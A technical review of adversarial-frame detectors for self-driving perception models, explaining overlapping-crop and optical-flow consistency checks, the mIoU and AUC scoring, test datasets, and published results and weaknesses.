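# Detecting adversarial frames in driving video with optical flow and overlapping image crops

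## What the detectors look for and what they are tested on

Self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance pass each camera image to a neural network, called the perception model, that identifies what is on the road. An adversarial frame is a video frame deliberately altered to make the perception model give a wrong output. The alteration, called the perturbation, can range from noise too faint for a person to notice to a plainly visible printed pattern. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, distinguish defences, which are meant to keep the model's output correct on an altered image, from detectors, which only classify an image as clean or altered.

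One family of detectors looks for disagreement between outputs that should match. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, proposed the crop check, which runs the model on overlapping crops of one frame and compares the results where the crops overlap. A crop is a rectangular part of a frame that the model processes separately. Some papers call it a patch, a word that otherwise means a visible attack pattern. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, introduced the flow check, which compares the model's output on the current frame with its output on a pseudo frame, an estimate of the current frame built from an earlier one. A third variant, prediction comparison, uses no pseudo frame and compares the model's current output with its stored output from a moment earlier.

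### What the models output, and what an attack does to it

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class label, such as road, sidewalk, person or sky, so a 2048 × 1024 pixel image gets about 2.1 million labels. Object detection instead gives a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. In *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, Mu (2024) attacked and then protected YOLOv5, an object detector that generates 25,200 candidate boxes per image. A clean-up step keeps the confident boxes and drops duplicates.

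To make something disappear from a segmentation model's output, an attacker has to choose a replacement label, because the model labels every pixel. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) replaced each pedestrian pixel's label with that of the nearest background pixel, then computed a single noise pattern that pushed the model towards this altered result on any street image. On images not used to compute the noise, 92% of the pixels that the model had labelled as pedestrian changed label, while 86% of the other pixels kept theirs. An object detector can return nothing, so Mu's pattern removes boxes by lowering their confidence below the cut-off.

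Attacks can also add false objects to a model's output. The pattern in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) makes a segmentation model label part of the road as fence or sidewalk, even on pixels the pattern does not cover. A car might then brake hard or swerve. The patterns in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) both shift the boxes around real objects and add boxes where there is nothing. An attack can even relabel the whole frame. In their crop-check work, Xiao and colleagues made segmentation models output a Hello Kitty picture, or a street scene with no cars, in place of the street the camera recorded.

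The size of the change an attack makes matters a good deal for detection. Two outputs can disagree on many pixels when an attack replaces the entire output, but on very few when it hides one distant pedestrian.

### The kinds of perturbation

Five kinds turn up in driving research:

- Full-frame noise computed per frame: the attacker works out, for one particular image, which way to nudge each pixel so that the model's error grows, and keeps every nudge under a small cap.
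- Universal noise: the attacker averages that calculation over many images and adds the resulting pattern to every frame.
- Adversarial patches: the attacker prints or displays a visible pattern, having trained it over many positions, sizes or backgrounds so that it survives changes of view.
- Projected light: the attacker shines a pattern onto an object, as in *SLAP* (2020), where a projector two metres away lit up a real stop sign.
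- Interference with the camera: the attacker spoils the image as it forms, with sound that upsets the image stabiliser and blurs the picture, with radio signals that leave noisy dots and coloured stripes, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, describe, or with a sticker or scratch on the lens.

An attack can combine more than one of these kinds. For example, *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, covers a patch that has no effect until sound also disturbs the camera. Attacks also differ in which cars they affect. A patch on a road sign affects every car that passes, while a scratched lens affects one car wherever it goes (He, Zhuang and colleagues, *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, 2026).

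### Why disagreement is a clue

A road scene barely changes when the view shifts by a few pixels or a fraction of a second passes, so the model's output should barely change either. A car detected ahead should be in roughly the same place half a second later. Noise computed for one image lacks this stability because the attacker tuned it to one exact arrangement of pixels. According to Shekhar and colleagues, it does not carry over to images taken from other angles or in other light. Cutting the frame into crops, or replacing it with an estimate from earlier frames, disturbs the arrangement, and this tends to change the model's output much more for an attacked frame than for a clean one.

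Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with one street image. Two overlapping crops of the clean version agreed at 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 (mIoU, explained below), while the agreement for four attacked versions was between 0.05 and 0.09. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) reports a similar drop between successive frames from LiDAR, a laser scanner. The overlap between the sets of objects detected in those frames clusters around 0.8 on clean data and often drops well below 0.3 under three standard attacks. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) applies the same reasoning to models that classify whole videos.

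The idea does not cover every attack. Universal noise and adversarial patches are designed to work on more than one input. A patch may still be detectable when it first comes into view, because objects that were there half a second earlier suddenly vanish from the output. But if the patch was in view all along, the earlier and current outputs could both be wrong in the same way. The scratch that He and colleagues studied poses a similar problem because it produces a streak of light that follows the other car's headlights from frame to frame.

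Clean outputs can also be inconsistent, for example when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van or a label flickers along the edge of a kerb. Xiao and colleagues found that the labels from different crops of clean images varied most at the boundaries between objects.

### Flow, overlap and error rates

Optical flow is an estimate, for each pixel, of how far and in which direction the image content moved between two frames. If a point on a tail light moves from column 800, row 400 in one frame to column 806, row 402 in the next, the flow at that pixel is (6, 2), meaning six pixels to the right and two down. Warping moves each pixel of the old frame along its flow, so the colour at (800, 400) goes to (806, 402). The result is a pseudo frame that lines up with the new frame. Warping can move labels in the same way.

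Some parts of a pseudo frame have no matching source in the earlier frame, such as a stretch of road that a lorry was hiding. Driving video also has a lot of flow to estimate, because the camera is moving and even parked cars shift across the image. On KITTI, a driving benchmark, this is the main reason *FlowIt* (2026), an estimator that works from two frames, trails methods that use more frames.

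Intersection over union, or IoU, measures how well two regions match: the area they share, divided by the area they cover together. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, write it as TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the pixels that the model rightly assigned to a class, FP those it wrongly assigned and FN those it missed. The mean over classes (or over boxes) is mIoU. Researchers normally use it to compare a model's output with human labels. On the road there are no human labels, so a detector compares one output of the model with another. If nᵢⱼ is the number of pixels that have label i in one output and label j in the other, and n is the number of classes that appear, then

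mIoU = (1/n) Σᵢ [ nᵢᵢ / (Σⱼ nᵢⱼ + Σⱼ nⱼᵢ − nᵢᵢ) ].

Suppose the overlap has 100 pixels. Both outputs label 80 of them "road" and 10 "car", but one output labels the last 10 "car" and the other labels them "road". The IoU is 80/90 for road and 10/20 for car. The mean is only 0.69, even though the outputs agree on 90% of the pixels, because a small class counts as much as a large one. The 0.70 for the clean street image is therefore less alarming than it looks. A high score only means that the two outputs agree, and they can agree on the wrong label.

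The detector flags a frame when the frame's score passes a threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean frames it flags. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked frame as more suspicious than a random clean one, with 50% being chance. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but a detector in a car has to use one particular threshold, and its error rate there can be uncomfortably high even when its AUC is good. For example, Zhang and colleagues built a detector for radio interference that reaches an AUC of up to 99.6%, but its lowest equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of missed attacks equals the false alarm rate, is 2.7%.

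### Cityscapes, BDD100K and CARLA

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of real images and one simulator. For Cityscapes, Cordts and colleagues recorded video at 17 frames a second while driving through 50 cities, most of them German. Annotators labelled 5,000 images of 2048 by 1024 pixels, pixel by pixel, spending more than an hour and a half on each. They used 30 classes, of which the benchmark scores 19. Each labelled image is the 20th frame of a 30-frame snippet, so a flow check has earlier frames to compare. But a snippet lasts under two seconds, which is too short to show how often the check would raise false alarms on a real journey. The team also did not record in heavy rain or snow, so a false alarm rate measured on Cityscapes does not cover those conditions.

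BDD100K is better on both counts. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents 100,000 dashcam videos from drivers in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. Each lasts about 40 seconds at 30 frames a second, in 720p resolution. Roughly half were filmed at night, and many show rain or snow. But for single-image tasks, only the frame at the ten-second mark is labelled, though 2,000 of the videos also have tracking boxes at five frames a second. Researchers need labels to show that an attack damaged the output, even though a consistency check can run without them. Yu and colleagues also found that segmentation models trained on one of the two datasets did much worse on the other, and detection thresholds may well transfer poorly too.

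Neither collection contains any attacks, so researchers add their own, usually by changing the pixels of stored files. Noise added this way reaches the model exactly as the attacker computed it. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work directly in the physical world, because it requires precise control of the digital image. The closest real-world equivalent is probably an attacker who feeds manipulated images into the link between camera and computer. *SoK* (2024), a survey of camera security, includes this route.

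Air, lens and sensor all alter a pattern filmed on a road, as do changes in distance, angle and light. The SLAP projector could produce fewer colours as the surroundings got brighter, and it was later tested outdoors from a moving car. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) recommends projection mainly against parked vehicles and traffic cones, because moving targets are difficult to hit. Mu's test material falls between filmed patterns and noise added to stored files. It consists of real BDD100K clips with a patch pasted in by software, which drifts smoothly between random points and grows and shrinks, but is not attached to a real sign or truck. Testing on digitally added patterns probably makes the detectors look better than they would against filmed ones. Crop and flow checks disturb the image, and a filmed pattern that works has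 already survived several disturbances, which noise in a stored file never had to do.

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (*CARLA*, 2017) built it because tests with real cars cost too much for most research groups and some situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. The user sets the weather, traffic and cameras, and the simulator automatically provides exact depth, segmentation labels and object boxes. The first release had two towns. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses six towns with version 0.9.15.

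In the CARLA simulator, unlike in a recording, a wrong output can change what happens next. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two driving systems along a 1,130-metre route with blur, coloured stripes and ghost objects. The driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic offences, fell by up to 99%. Attacking only some of the frames was enough to cause catastrophic failures. These tests cannot establish how real cameras behave, because CARLA's images are computer graphics and Sahu and colleagues produced the blur in software rather than by aiming sound at a camera.

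### What to compare, with what, and how to score it

A consistency detector compares model outputs, usually pixel labels or object boxes. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead compares outputs across tasks. It runs object detection and instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately, on the same image and looks for objects on which the results differ.

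Detectors also differ in what they compare a frame with. Comparing crops of the same frame works even on a single photograph. An earlier frame provides independent evidence, but only if that frame was clean. If a car has several cameras, a detector can also compare their views. The detector by Sahu and colleagues compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, as well as images from two successive moments.

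Detectors also differ in how they score agreement. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) suits segmentation outputs, and the overlap between matched boxes suits bounding boxes. Some detectors take the difference between the model's raw output numbers. Sahu and colleagues train a network to judge agreement, which requires attacked frames for training, whereas a simple score needs only clean frames. For the crop check, Xiao and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest agreement they saw on a set of clean images.

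## Building a check from overlapping crops

Xiao and colleagues designed the crop check to work with a segmentation model as it stands, without retraining.

### The procedure

For each frame, the steps are:

1. Pick a random position for a square crop with a side of s pixels.
2. Move right by a random number of pixels and down by another, both within fixed bounds, and take a second crop of the same size there.
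3. Run the segmentation model on each crop separately and keep the most probable class for each pixel.
4. Cut the region that the crops share out of both outputs, so that every pixel in it has two labels.
5. Compute the mIoU between the two sets of labels.
6. Repeat for K pairs of crops and average the K scores.
7. Flag the frame if the average falls below the threshold.

The score does not use the model's output for the whole frame, which is the output the car acts on. In the published pseudocode, the line that cuts out the second crop mistakenly uses v₃ as a vertical coordinate instead of v₂.

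In step 5, the IoU of a class is the number of pixels that have its label in both outputs, divided by the number that have it in either. Here are two invented overlaps of 100 pixels each, with road and car as the only classes:

| | Clean frame | Attacked frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Road in both outputs | 60 | 20 |
| Car in both outputs | 30 | 10 |
| Road in the first, car in the second | 5 | 40 |
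| Car in the first, road in the second | 5 | 30 |
| IoU for road | 60/70 = 0.86 | 20/90 = 0.22 |
| IoU for car | 30/40 = 0.75 | 10/80 = 0.125 |
| mIoU | 0.80 | 0.17 |

In the clean frame, each output labels 65 pixels as road, and both label 60 of the same pixels as road, so the denominator for road is 65 + 65 − 60 = 70.

Xiao and colleagues average over the classes "appearing in both" outputs, which could mean only the classes the two outputs share or every class found in either one. Suppose that one of the 60 road pixels in the clean frame becomes "pole" in the second output only. If the average leaves out classes that only one output contains, the score stays at 0.80. If it includes them, pole enters with an IoU of zero and the score drops to 0.53. Either reading can work, but the threshold has to come from clean images scored in the same way.

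### Crop size, shift and number of pairs

Xiao and colleagues used crops of 512 by 512 pixels, the same size they had used to train the models. They avoided very small crops because these make segmentation less accurate even on clean images. A segmentation model labels a pixel partly from what surrounds it. A small crop from the side of a bus might contain only a flat painted surface, which could just as well be a wall. Two such crops could easily get different labels without any attack, and clean frames would then score like attacked ones.

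The exact crop size doesn't seem to be critical. When they drew the side length at random between 384 and 512 pixels, the Cityscapes results barely changed. They report similar results for BDD100K, but the supplement prints identical figures for one of the two models on both datasets, apparently a copying error, so only the other model's BDD100K figures are usable. In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) re-ran the check on frames of 1024 by 512 pixels and found that 256-pixel crops worked best, which is the same share of the frame as 512 pixels at full Cityscapes resolution.

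The two crops are shifted 32 to 64 pixels from each other in each direction. With no shift they would be identical and always agree, and with a shift close to their full width of 512 pixels they would share almost nothing to compare. A shift of 32 pixels in each direction leaves a shared square of 480 by 480 pixels, or 88% of the crop's area. A shift of 64 leaves 448 by 448, or 77%. Each crop therefore contains only an L-shaped strip, along two of its sides, that the other lacks.

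The number of pairs, K, was 1, 5, 10 or 50. A single pair may land on an easy stretch of road or a cluttered group of bicycles. Averaging over more pairs reduces the effect of where any one pair lands, but each additional pair requires two more model runs.

More pairs also cover more of the frame, since one crop covers only an eighth of a full-size Cityscapes image. The published rule for choosing crop positions covers the frame unevenly. At mid-height, about one pair in three overlaps at the centre of the frame, but only about one in ten overlaps at a point 200 pixels from the left edge. Overlaps never reach the outermost 34 or so pixels along the top and left, or the outermost 65 or so along the bottom and right. Anyone building the check for a car would want to change this, because pedestrians often enter the picture from the side.

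### Where labels change from crop to crop

Before scoring whole frames, Xiao and colleagues looked at how stable the label of a single pixel is. They drew K random crops that all contained the pixel, ran the model on each and noted the winning class. If V[j] is the share of crops in which pixel m got class j, its entropy is

H(m) = −Σⱼ V[j] log V[j].

With natural logarithms, a pixel labeled road in all ten crops has an entropy of 0. The entropy is 0.50 if the pixel is labeled road in eight crops and sidewalk in two, and 0.69 if the labels split evenly.

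Plotting this entropy for every pixel produces a heat map of the frame. On clean images the high values lie along the borders between objects, while attacked images have higher entropy overall. Xiao and colleagues interpret the clean pattern to mean that borders are harder to predict and that the surroundings matter more there. This seems right, because nearly all the evidence in the middle of a car supports "car", but at its edge the evidence for "car" and "road" is almost balanced, so a slightly different view can change the label.

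Disagreement at object borders lowers the score of clean frames. Suppose the second output is shifted one pixel to the right. A stretch of road 600 pixels wide still has an IoU above 0.99, but a pole six pixels wide drops to 5/7, or 0.71, and mIoU gives the pole as much weight as the road. A clean street full of poles, signs and cyclists should therefore score lower than a clean empty motorway.

This entropy depends only on the votes, not on how confident the model was in each one. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) instead compute entropy from the class probabilities in a single run on the whole frame. A model that is sure of "road" in one crop and equally sure of "fence" in the next has high entropy by votes but low entropy by probabilities.

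### Why cropping unsettles an attack

Xiao and colleagues attribute the effect to context. A segmentation model labels each pixel using its surroundings, and the attacker computes the perturbation for the surroundings in the full frame. A crop removes some of those surroundings, which weakens the perturbation.

They found that crops of attacked frames disagreed, with low mIoU between crops and high vote entropy, and that this disagreement separated attacked frames from clean ones well. They did not measure how much of the attack survives inside one crop or show that the missing context weakens it, so this explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture.

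It is also an incomplete explanation, because the check would miss a perturbation that lost all its effect in the crops. Both crops would get correct labels and agree with each other, while the output for the whole frame stayed wrong. The check would also miss a perturbation that kept all its effect, since both crops would get the attacker's labels and agree where they overlap. A low score requires a perturbation strong enough to spoil the labels in a crop but too weak to control them. Comparing the crops with the whole-frame output as well would take little extra computation and should catch perturbations that lose their effect in the crops.

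A separate experiment by the same team also suggests that these perturbations are fragile. They trained three copies of one segmentation model from different starting weights and attacked each copy until at least 96% of the pixels took the attacker's label. Images that fooled one copy had little effect on the other two. They suggest that the perturbation may concentrate on regions whose context each copy uses differently, but they left the reason to future work. However, a perturbation that fails on another model may still work on another crop.

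### Results on Cityscapes and BDD100K

Xiao and colleagues tested two attacks, both of which add noise to the full frame. Dense adversary generation (DAG) repeatedly finds the pixels that don't yet have the attacker's chosen label and adjusts the image slightly to move them towards it, until most have that label. Houdini minimises a loss that combines the task's error measure with the margin between the model's scores for the actual and predicted outputs.

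The models under attack were DRN (a dilated residual network with 16.4 million parameters) and DLA (deep layer aggregation, with 18.1 million). Both are convolutional, so they build their outputs from small local windows of the image. On Cityscapes, the attacker's target was either a Hello Kitty picture or a single flat colour. On BDD100K, it was either Hello Kitty or a real street without cars.

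They also built a blur check as a baseline. It runs the model on the frame and on a blurred copy, then computes the mIoU between the two outputs. Blur strength is the standard deviation of a Gaussian filter, here 0.5, 3 or 5. The table lists the AUC in per cent, as a range over both attacks and both targets. Results for K = 10 match those for K = 50.

| Dataset and model | Crops, K = 1 | Crops, K = 5 | Crops, K = 50 | Blur 0.5 | Blur 3 | Blur 5 |
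| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes, DRN | 91–94 | 100 | 100 | 95–100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, DLA | 96–98 | 100 | 100 | 98–100 | 100 | 100 |
| BDD100K, DRN | 98–100 | 100 | 100 | 96–100 | 100 | 100 |
| BDD100K, DLA | 95–99 | 98–100 | 99–100 | 88–99 | 100 | 98–100 |

A single pair of crops separates most attacked frames from clean ones, and five pairs give an AUC of 100% on Cityscapes, rounded to the nearest per cent. Only the Houdini attack against DLA on BDD100K stays below 100%, reaching only 99% even with 50 pairs. Within each dataset, the single-pair check did better on the model that segmented clean images more accurately (DLA on Cityscapes, DRN on BDD100K). A weaker model's labels for clean images may vary more from crop to crop, which would explain this, but two models are too few to establish it.

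The blur check does just as well here. With a standard deviation of 3, it reaches 100% in every setting and needs only one extra run of the model, so these results give no reason to prefer crops. The argument for crops comes from Xiao and colleagues' finding that attackers who knew about the detector could defeat the blur check but had little success against the crop check.

The supplement by Xiao and colleagues adds three more targets: the words "ECCV 2018", a set of 19 coloured strips, and a version of the true labels with every class number increased by a constant. The last target keeps the outlines of the street and changes only the regions' labels. The check detected it about as well as the others, with an AUC of 91% to 99% for one pair of crops and at least 99% for five.

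The retest by Lis and colleagues is useful because it used different models, Bayesian SegNet and PSPNet, and came from a team with a rival detector. They attacked 500 Cityscapes and 1,000 BDD100K images with DAG and Houdini, trying to make the models predict either a single class everywhere or the renumbered labels. With 50 pairs of crops, the AUC was 98% to 100% for SegNet and 90% to 100% for PSPNet. The check works outside the team that invented it, but the 100% AUC does not hold for every model.

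### Repainted scenes and smaller changes

All of these attacks repaint the whole scene, so almost every overlap contains wrong labels, and the score fell below 0.1. Removing a single pedestrian would be much harder to detect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that clean overlaps contain eight classes with an IoU of 0.70 each, and that an attack hides the only pedestrian, who is near the centre of the frame. If a pair of crops covers the pedestrian and disagrees completely about that class, its score falls from 0.70 to 0.61. But about two pairs in three don't cover the pedestrian, so the average over many pairs falls only to about 0.67. Ordinary differences between clean streets could easily hide a drop of that size.

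Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested this on Cityscapes with four networks and 50 pairs of 256-pixel crops on half-size frames. When noise covered the whole image and targeted the whole output, the AUC was 89% to 100%. When the attacker altered only background areas and aimed to erase only vehicles and people, the AUC was 50% to 61%, close to guessing. For these attacks, they used images in which vehicles filled at least 8% of the frame, so a lone pedestrian would be a smaller target.

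The number of wrong pixels does not fully explain the drop. In another of their tests, the attacker placed an adversarial patch at the centre of every frame and tried to spoil the whole output. On the PSANet network, this changed the labels of 60% of the pixels, yet the crop check reached an AUC of only 65%. Nakka and Salzmann believe that under local attacks the agreement between crops stays much closer to that of clean images. This is probably due in part to geometry, since a crop that leaves out the patch is a clean image, and two crops that both contain it may well be wrong in the same way.

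### Transformer segmentation models

Newer segmentation models are often transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of an image. Nobody appears to have published a test of the crop check on one. Maag and colleagues attacked two transformers, SETR and SegFormer, on Cityscapes, but tested only their own uncertainty detector. The attacks often changed fewer pixels on the transformers than on convolutional models, and detection was correspondingly worse. The crop check may well have the same difficulty, because it also depends on how much the attack changes.

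Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, measured how much of an image affects the label at its centre. The area was fairly small for a convolutional model, almost the entire image for a plain vision transformer, and in between for Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows. They then put an adversarial patch of 150 by 150 pixels in the lower right corner and measured how closely the output matched the attacker's target. In one of two tests, the mIoU with the target was 6% for the convolutional model, 29% for Swin and 75% for the plain transformer. The images came from ADE20K, a general collection of scenes, so the figures may differ for driving.

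This wide reach could help or hurt the crop check. Cropping removes more of the context that a transformer uses, which might disrupt noise computed for the full frame more thoroughly but could also make clean labels less stable. An adversarial patch inside both crops could corrupt the output across each of them, possibly in matching ways.

The closest evidence on transformers comes from convolutional networks with added modules for gathering distant context. In Nakka and Salzmann's tests with whole-frame attacks, the crop check reached an AUC of 100% on FCN, a plain network without such modules, and 89% to 90% on the three networks that had them, two of which use attention. The check may therefore be somewhat weaker on transformers, but only a direct test would show whether it is.

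### Object detectors

No one seems to have published a test of the original crop check, which compares pairs of overlapping crops, on an object detector for driving either. Bounding boxes are awkward to compare between crops. If the edge of one crop cuts through a lorry that the other crop contains whole, the model may return a shorter box for it in the first crop, or none at all. The results from the two crops would then often disagree even on clean frames, unless the check ignored objects near the edges. Segmentation has less of a problem because each pixel has its own label.

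The most similar method finds people who hide from the YOLO detector by holding an adversarial patch. Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, start with a small region of the image and enlarge it. On a clean image, a person whom YOLO detects in a small region should still be detected in a larger one. On an attacked image, the person may be detected at first and then missed once the region includes enough of the patch, which the method treats as a sign of attack. Liang and colleagues concede that the method is relatively slow and suggest running it on a sample of frames or in parallel with the main detector. They designed it with surveillance cameras in mind, where people stand in plain view, rather than a moving car.

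*ObjectSeeker* (2022) also runs a detector on partial images, but uses the results to recover objects hidden by an adversarial patch. It blanks out the image on one side of a vertical or horizontal line and repeats this for a series of lines, so that some of the masked images contain no part of the patch. It then merges the boxes detected in all the masked images and removes duplicates. For some objects, the method comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide them. It doesn't produce a consistency score, but a box that appears only in masked images could be treated as a sign of an attack.

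More recent work compares models instead of crops. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* defines a score for how well two sets of objects match, which would also work for crops. Two objects match if they have the same class and their boxes overlap with an IoU above a cut-off such as 50%. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of objects matched in each set. If one set has eight objects, the other has ten, and six pairs match, the shares are 0.75 and 0.60 and the score is 0.67.

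The test used 1,000 BDD100K images and 30 pairings of an object detector with an instance segmentation model. Some of the models were transformers, and the noise was computed against one model at a time. Every pairing had an AUC above 85%, and most were above 95%. Noise computed against one model often damaged the other's output too, especially when both used the same type of feature-extracting network. In this test, the two damaged outputs still disagreed enough to reveal the attack. They differed, for example, in how many riders and motorcycles they contained, and some of these pairings had consistency scores close to zero.

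## Building a check from optical flow

AdvIT, the flow check by Xiao and colleagues, uses the perception model unchanged, as the crop check does. It adds an existing optical flow estimator and needs no training of its own, as Lo notes in *Adversarial Attacks & Defenses in Video* (2021).

### The procedure

For each new frame, the steps are:

1. Take the previous frame and estimate the optical flow between it and the current frame.
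2. Add a small random amount to the flow.
3. Warp the previous frame along this flow to get a pseudo frame.
4. Run the perception model on the current frame and on the pseudo frame.
5. Score how well the two outputs agree.
6. Do the same with older frames, up to k in all, and average the k scores.
7. Flag the frame if the average falls below a threshold.

Let R be the flow estimator, g the perception model, s the agreement score and α the random noise, which comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For the current frame Xₜ and the frame i steps before it, the pseudo frame is

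X̂ᵢ = warp(R(Xₜ₋ᵢ, Xₜ) + α, Xₜ₋ᵢ)

and the final score is

c = (1/k) Σᵢ s(g(Xₜ), g(X̂ᵢ)), with i running from 1 to k.

Xiao and colleagues estimated flow with FlowNet, a neural network, and set k to 1, 3 or 5. At the Cityscapes rate of 17 frames a second, five frames span 0.29 seconds. The noise α is mainly meant to stop an attacker who knows the check from predicting the exact pseudo frame.

Unlike the crop check, AdvIT scores the output that the car acts on, g(Xₜ). The car already computes that output, so the extra work is k flow estimates and k model runs. Xiao and colleagues report that this extra work takes about 0.03 to 0.4 seconds.

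Software usually warps backwards. To fill pixel (806, 402) of the pseudo frame, it follows the flow back to (800, 400) in the earlier frame and copies that colour. This gives every pixel a value, whereas pushing the old pixels forward leaves holes. The flow rarely leads to the exact centre of a pixel, so the software blends the four nearest ones (bilinear interpolation). *OneFixer* (2026), a method for refining computer-rendered driving scenes, measures flicker between frames with this kind of warping and leaves out any pixel whose source lies outside the earlier image. A flow check should leave out such pixels too.

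Two other papers estimate a frame from its neighbours in different ways. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* divides the frame into blocks and, for each one, searches the neighbouring frame for the block with the smallest average difference in brightness. It uses these matches to replace attacked frames with versions rebuilt from clean ones. *PAT* (2021) builds its estimate from the frames on both sides of the current one. In a car, waiting for the next frame would delay the check by about 59 milliseconds at 17 frames a second.

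### Why warping exposes noise

Every colour in the pseudo frame comes from the earlier frame. The current frame affects only the flow, which determines where each colour goes. If an attacker has altered only the current frame, the pseudo frame contains none of the adversarial noise. The model should label the real street in the pseudo frame and the attacker's version in the current frame, so the two outputs will disagree.

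An attacker who alters every frame also adds noise to the earlier frames, and warping carries that noise into the pseudo frame. The warping distorts the noise pattern, though, because different parts of the scene move by different amounts and interpolation blends neighbouring pixels.

Suppose two adjacent road pixels have brightness 120 and 122, and the noise adds 8 to the first and subtracts 8 from the second. If the flow leads to a point halfway between them, the new pixel is their average, to which the road contributes 121 and the noise contributes 0. If the flow leads to a point a quarter of the way from the first pixel to the second, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and half the noise remains. If it leads exactly to the first pixel, all the noise remains.

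Interpolation weakens noise much less when the noise changes gradually. Values of +8 and +7 average to +7.5, which is almost full strength. This may partly explain why AdvIT struggles with some newer attacks. *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* (Song, Cong and colleagues, 2024) describes AdvIT as less effective against U3D and StyleFool, two attacks on action-recognition models. The paper attributes this to the attacks' coherence over time, and also shows that U3D's noise varies smoothly from pixel to pixel.

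A stationary car is another difficult case because the flow over most of the image is zero, so the pseudo frame is nearly a copy of the earlier frame, including the attacker's noise. If the attacker aimed both frames at the same wrong output, the two outputs will agree. Only the random noise added to the flow would disturb the copy, so a builder could add more of it whenever the car stands still. Xiao and colleagues do not break down their supplementary results by how much the camera moved, so the size of this weakness is unknown.

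Warping also moves an adversarial patch along with the sign or vehicle it is on, so the flow check will probably catch the patch only while some of the k earlier frames do not yet show it. With k = 5 and 17 frames a second, that is the first third of a second after the patch appears.

The attacked frame can still influence the pseudo frame through the flow. According to *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (2022), attacks on video models corrupt the estimated motion, so the warped frame no longer matches the real one. The method uses this mismatch to correct the video and restore the right output. Such accidental corruption probably helps a flow check, because a garbled pseudo frame is unlikely to produce the output the attacker chose. Deliberate attacks on the flow network, such as the adversarial patches in *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019),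 are more worrying.

### Scoring labels

According to Lo, AdvIT's score for segmentation is pixel-wise accuracy, the share of pixels that have the same label in both outputs. The crop check's mIoU would also work, but the two measures respond differently to small objects.

A pedestrian 60 pixels wide and 150 tall covers 9,000 of the 2.1 million pixels in a Cityscapes frame. If an attack hides this person, pixel accuracy falls by only 0.004, which is too little for any threshold to detect. If this is the only pedestrian, mIoU falls by much more, 0.09 in the similar example given for the crop check. However, mIoU also gives extra weight to the poles and distant signs that warping tends to blur or misplace, so clean frames will have lower and more variable scores. Either measure should detect an attack that repaints the whole scene, but mIoU is the better starting point for one that hides a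 single person, though its threshold will need to be set more carefully.

Xiao and colleagues also tested human pose estimation and action recognition, which produce neither pixel labels nor boxes. For pose estimation, which locates a person's joints, the score is the mean squared error between the two outputs. For action recognition, the score measures the difference between the two sets of class probabilities over a whole clip. A high value of either score means the outputs disagree, so the detector flags values above the threshold.

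### Scoring boxes

For object detection, the score needs a way to pair up boxes. Let one box have its upper left corner at (x₁, y₁) and its lower right corner at (x₂, y₂), with width w and height h, and mark the other box's values with a prime. The area they share is

A = max(0, min(x₂, x₂′) − max(x₁, x₁′)) × max(0, min(y₂, y₂′) − max(y₁, y₁′))

and their IoU is A / (wh + w′h′ − A).

For example, the boxes (0, 0, 10, 10) and (5, 0, 15, 10) overlap from 5 to 10 horizontally and 0 to 10 vertically, so the overlap area A is 5 × 10 = 50. Each box has an area of 100, so together they cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150. The IoU is 50/150, or 1/3.

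For each box in the pseudo frame's output, AdvIT finds the highest IoU with any box in the current frame's output, then averages these values over all the pseudo frame's boxes. Xiao and colleagues state that the comparison ignores class labels. The published pseudocode mistakenly swaps the loop limits, using the number of boxes in the current frame to loop over the pseudo frame's boxes and vice versa, so it works as described only if the two numbers are equal.

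It also doesn't cover empty outputs. If an attack removes every box from the current frame, the maximum is undefined, and the score should be set to 0. If both outputs are empty, as on a clear road, a score of 1 makes sense. If only the pseudo frame's output is empty, the average is undefined, and the builder has to decide what to do.

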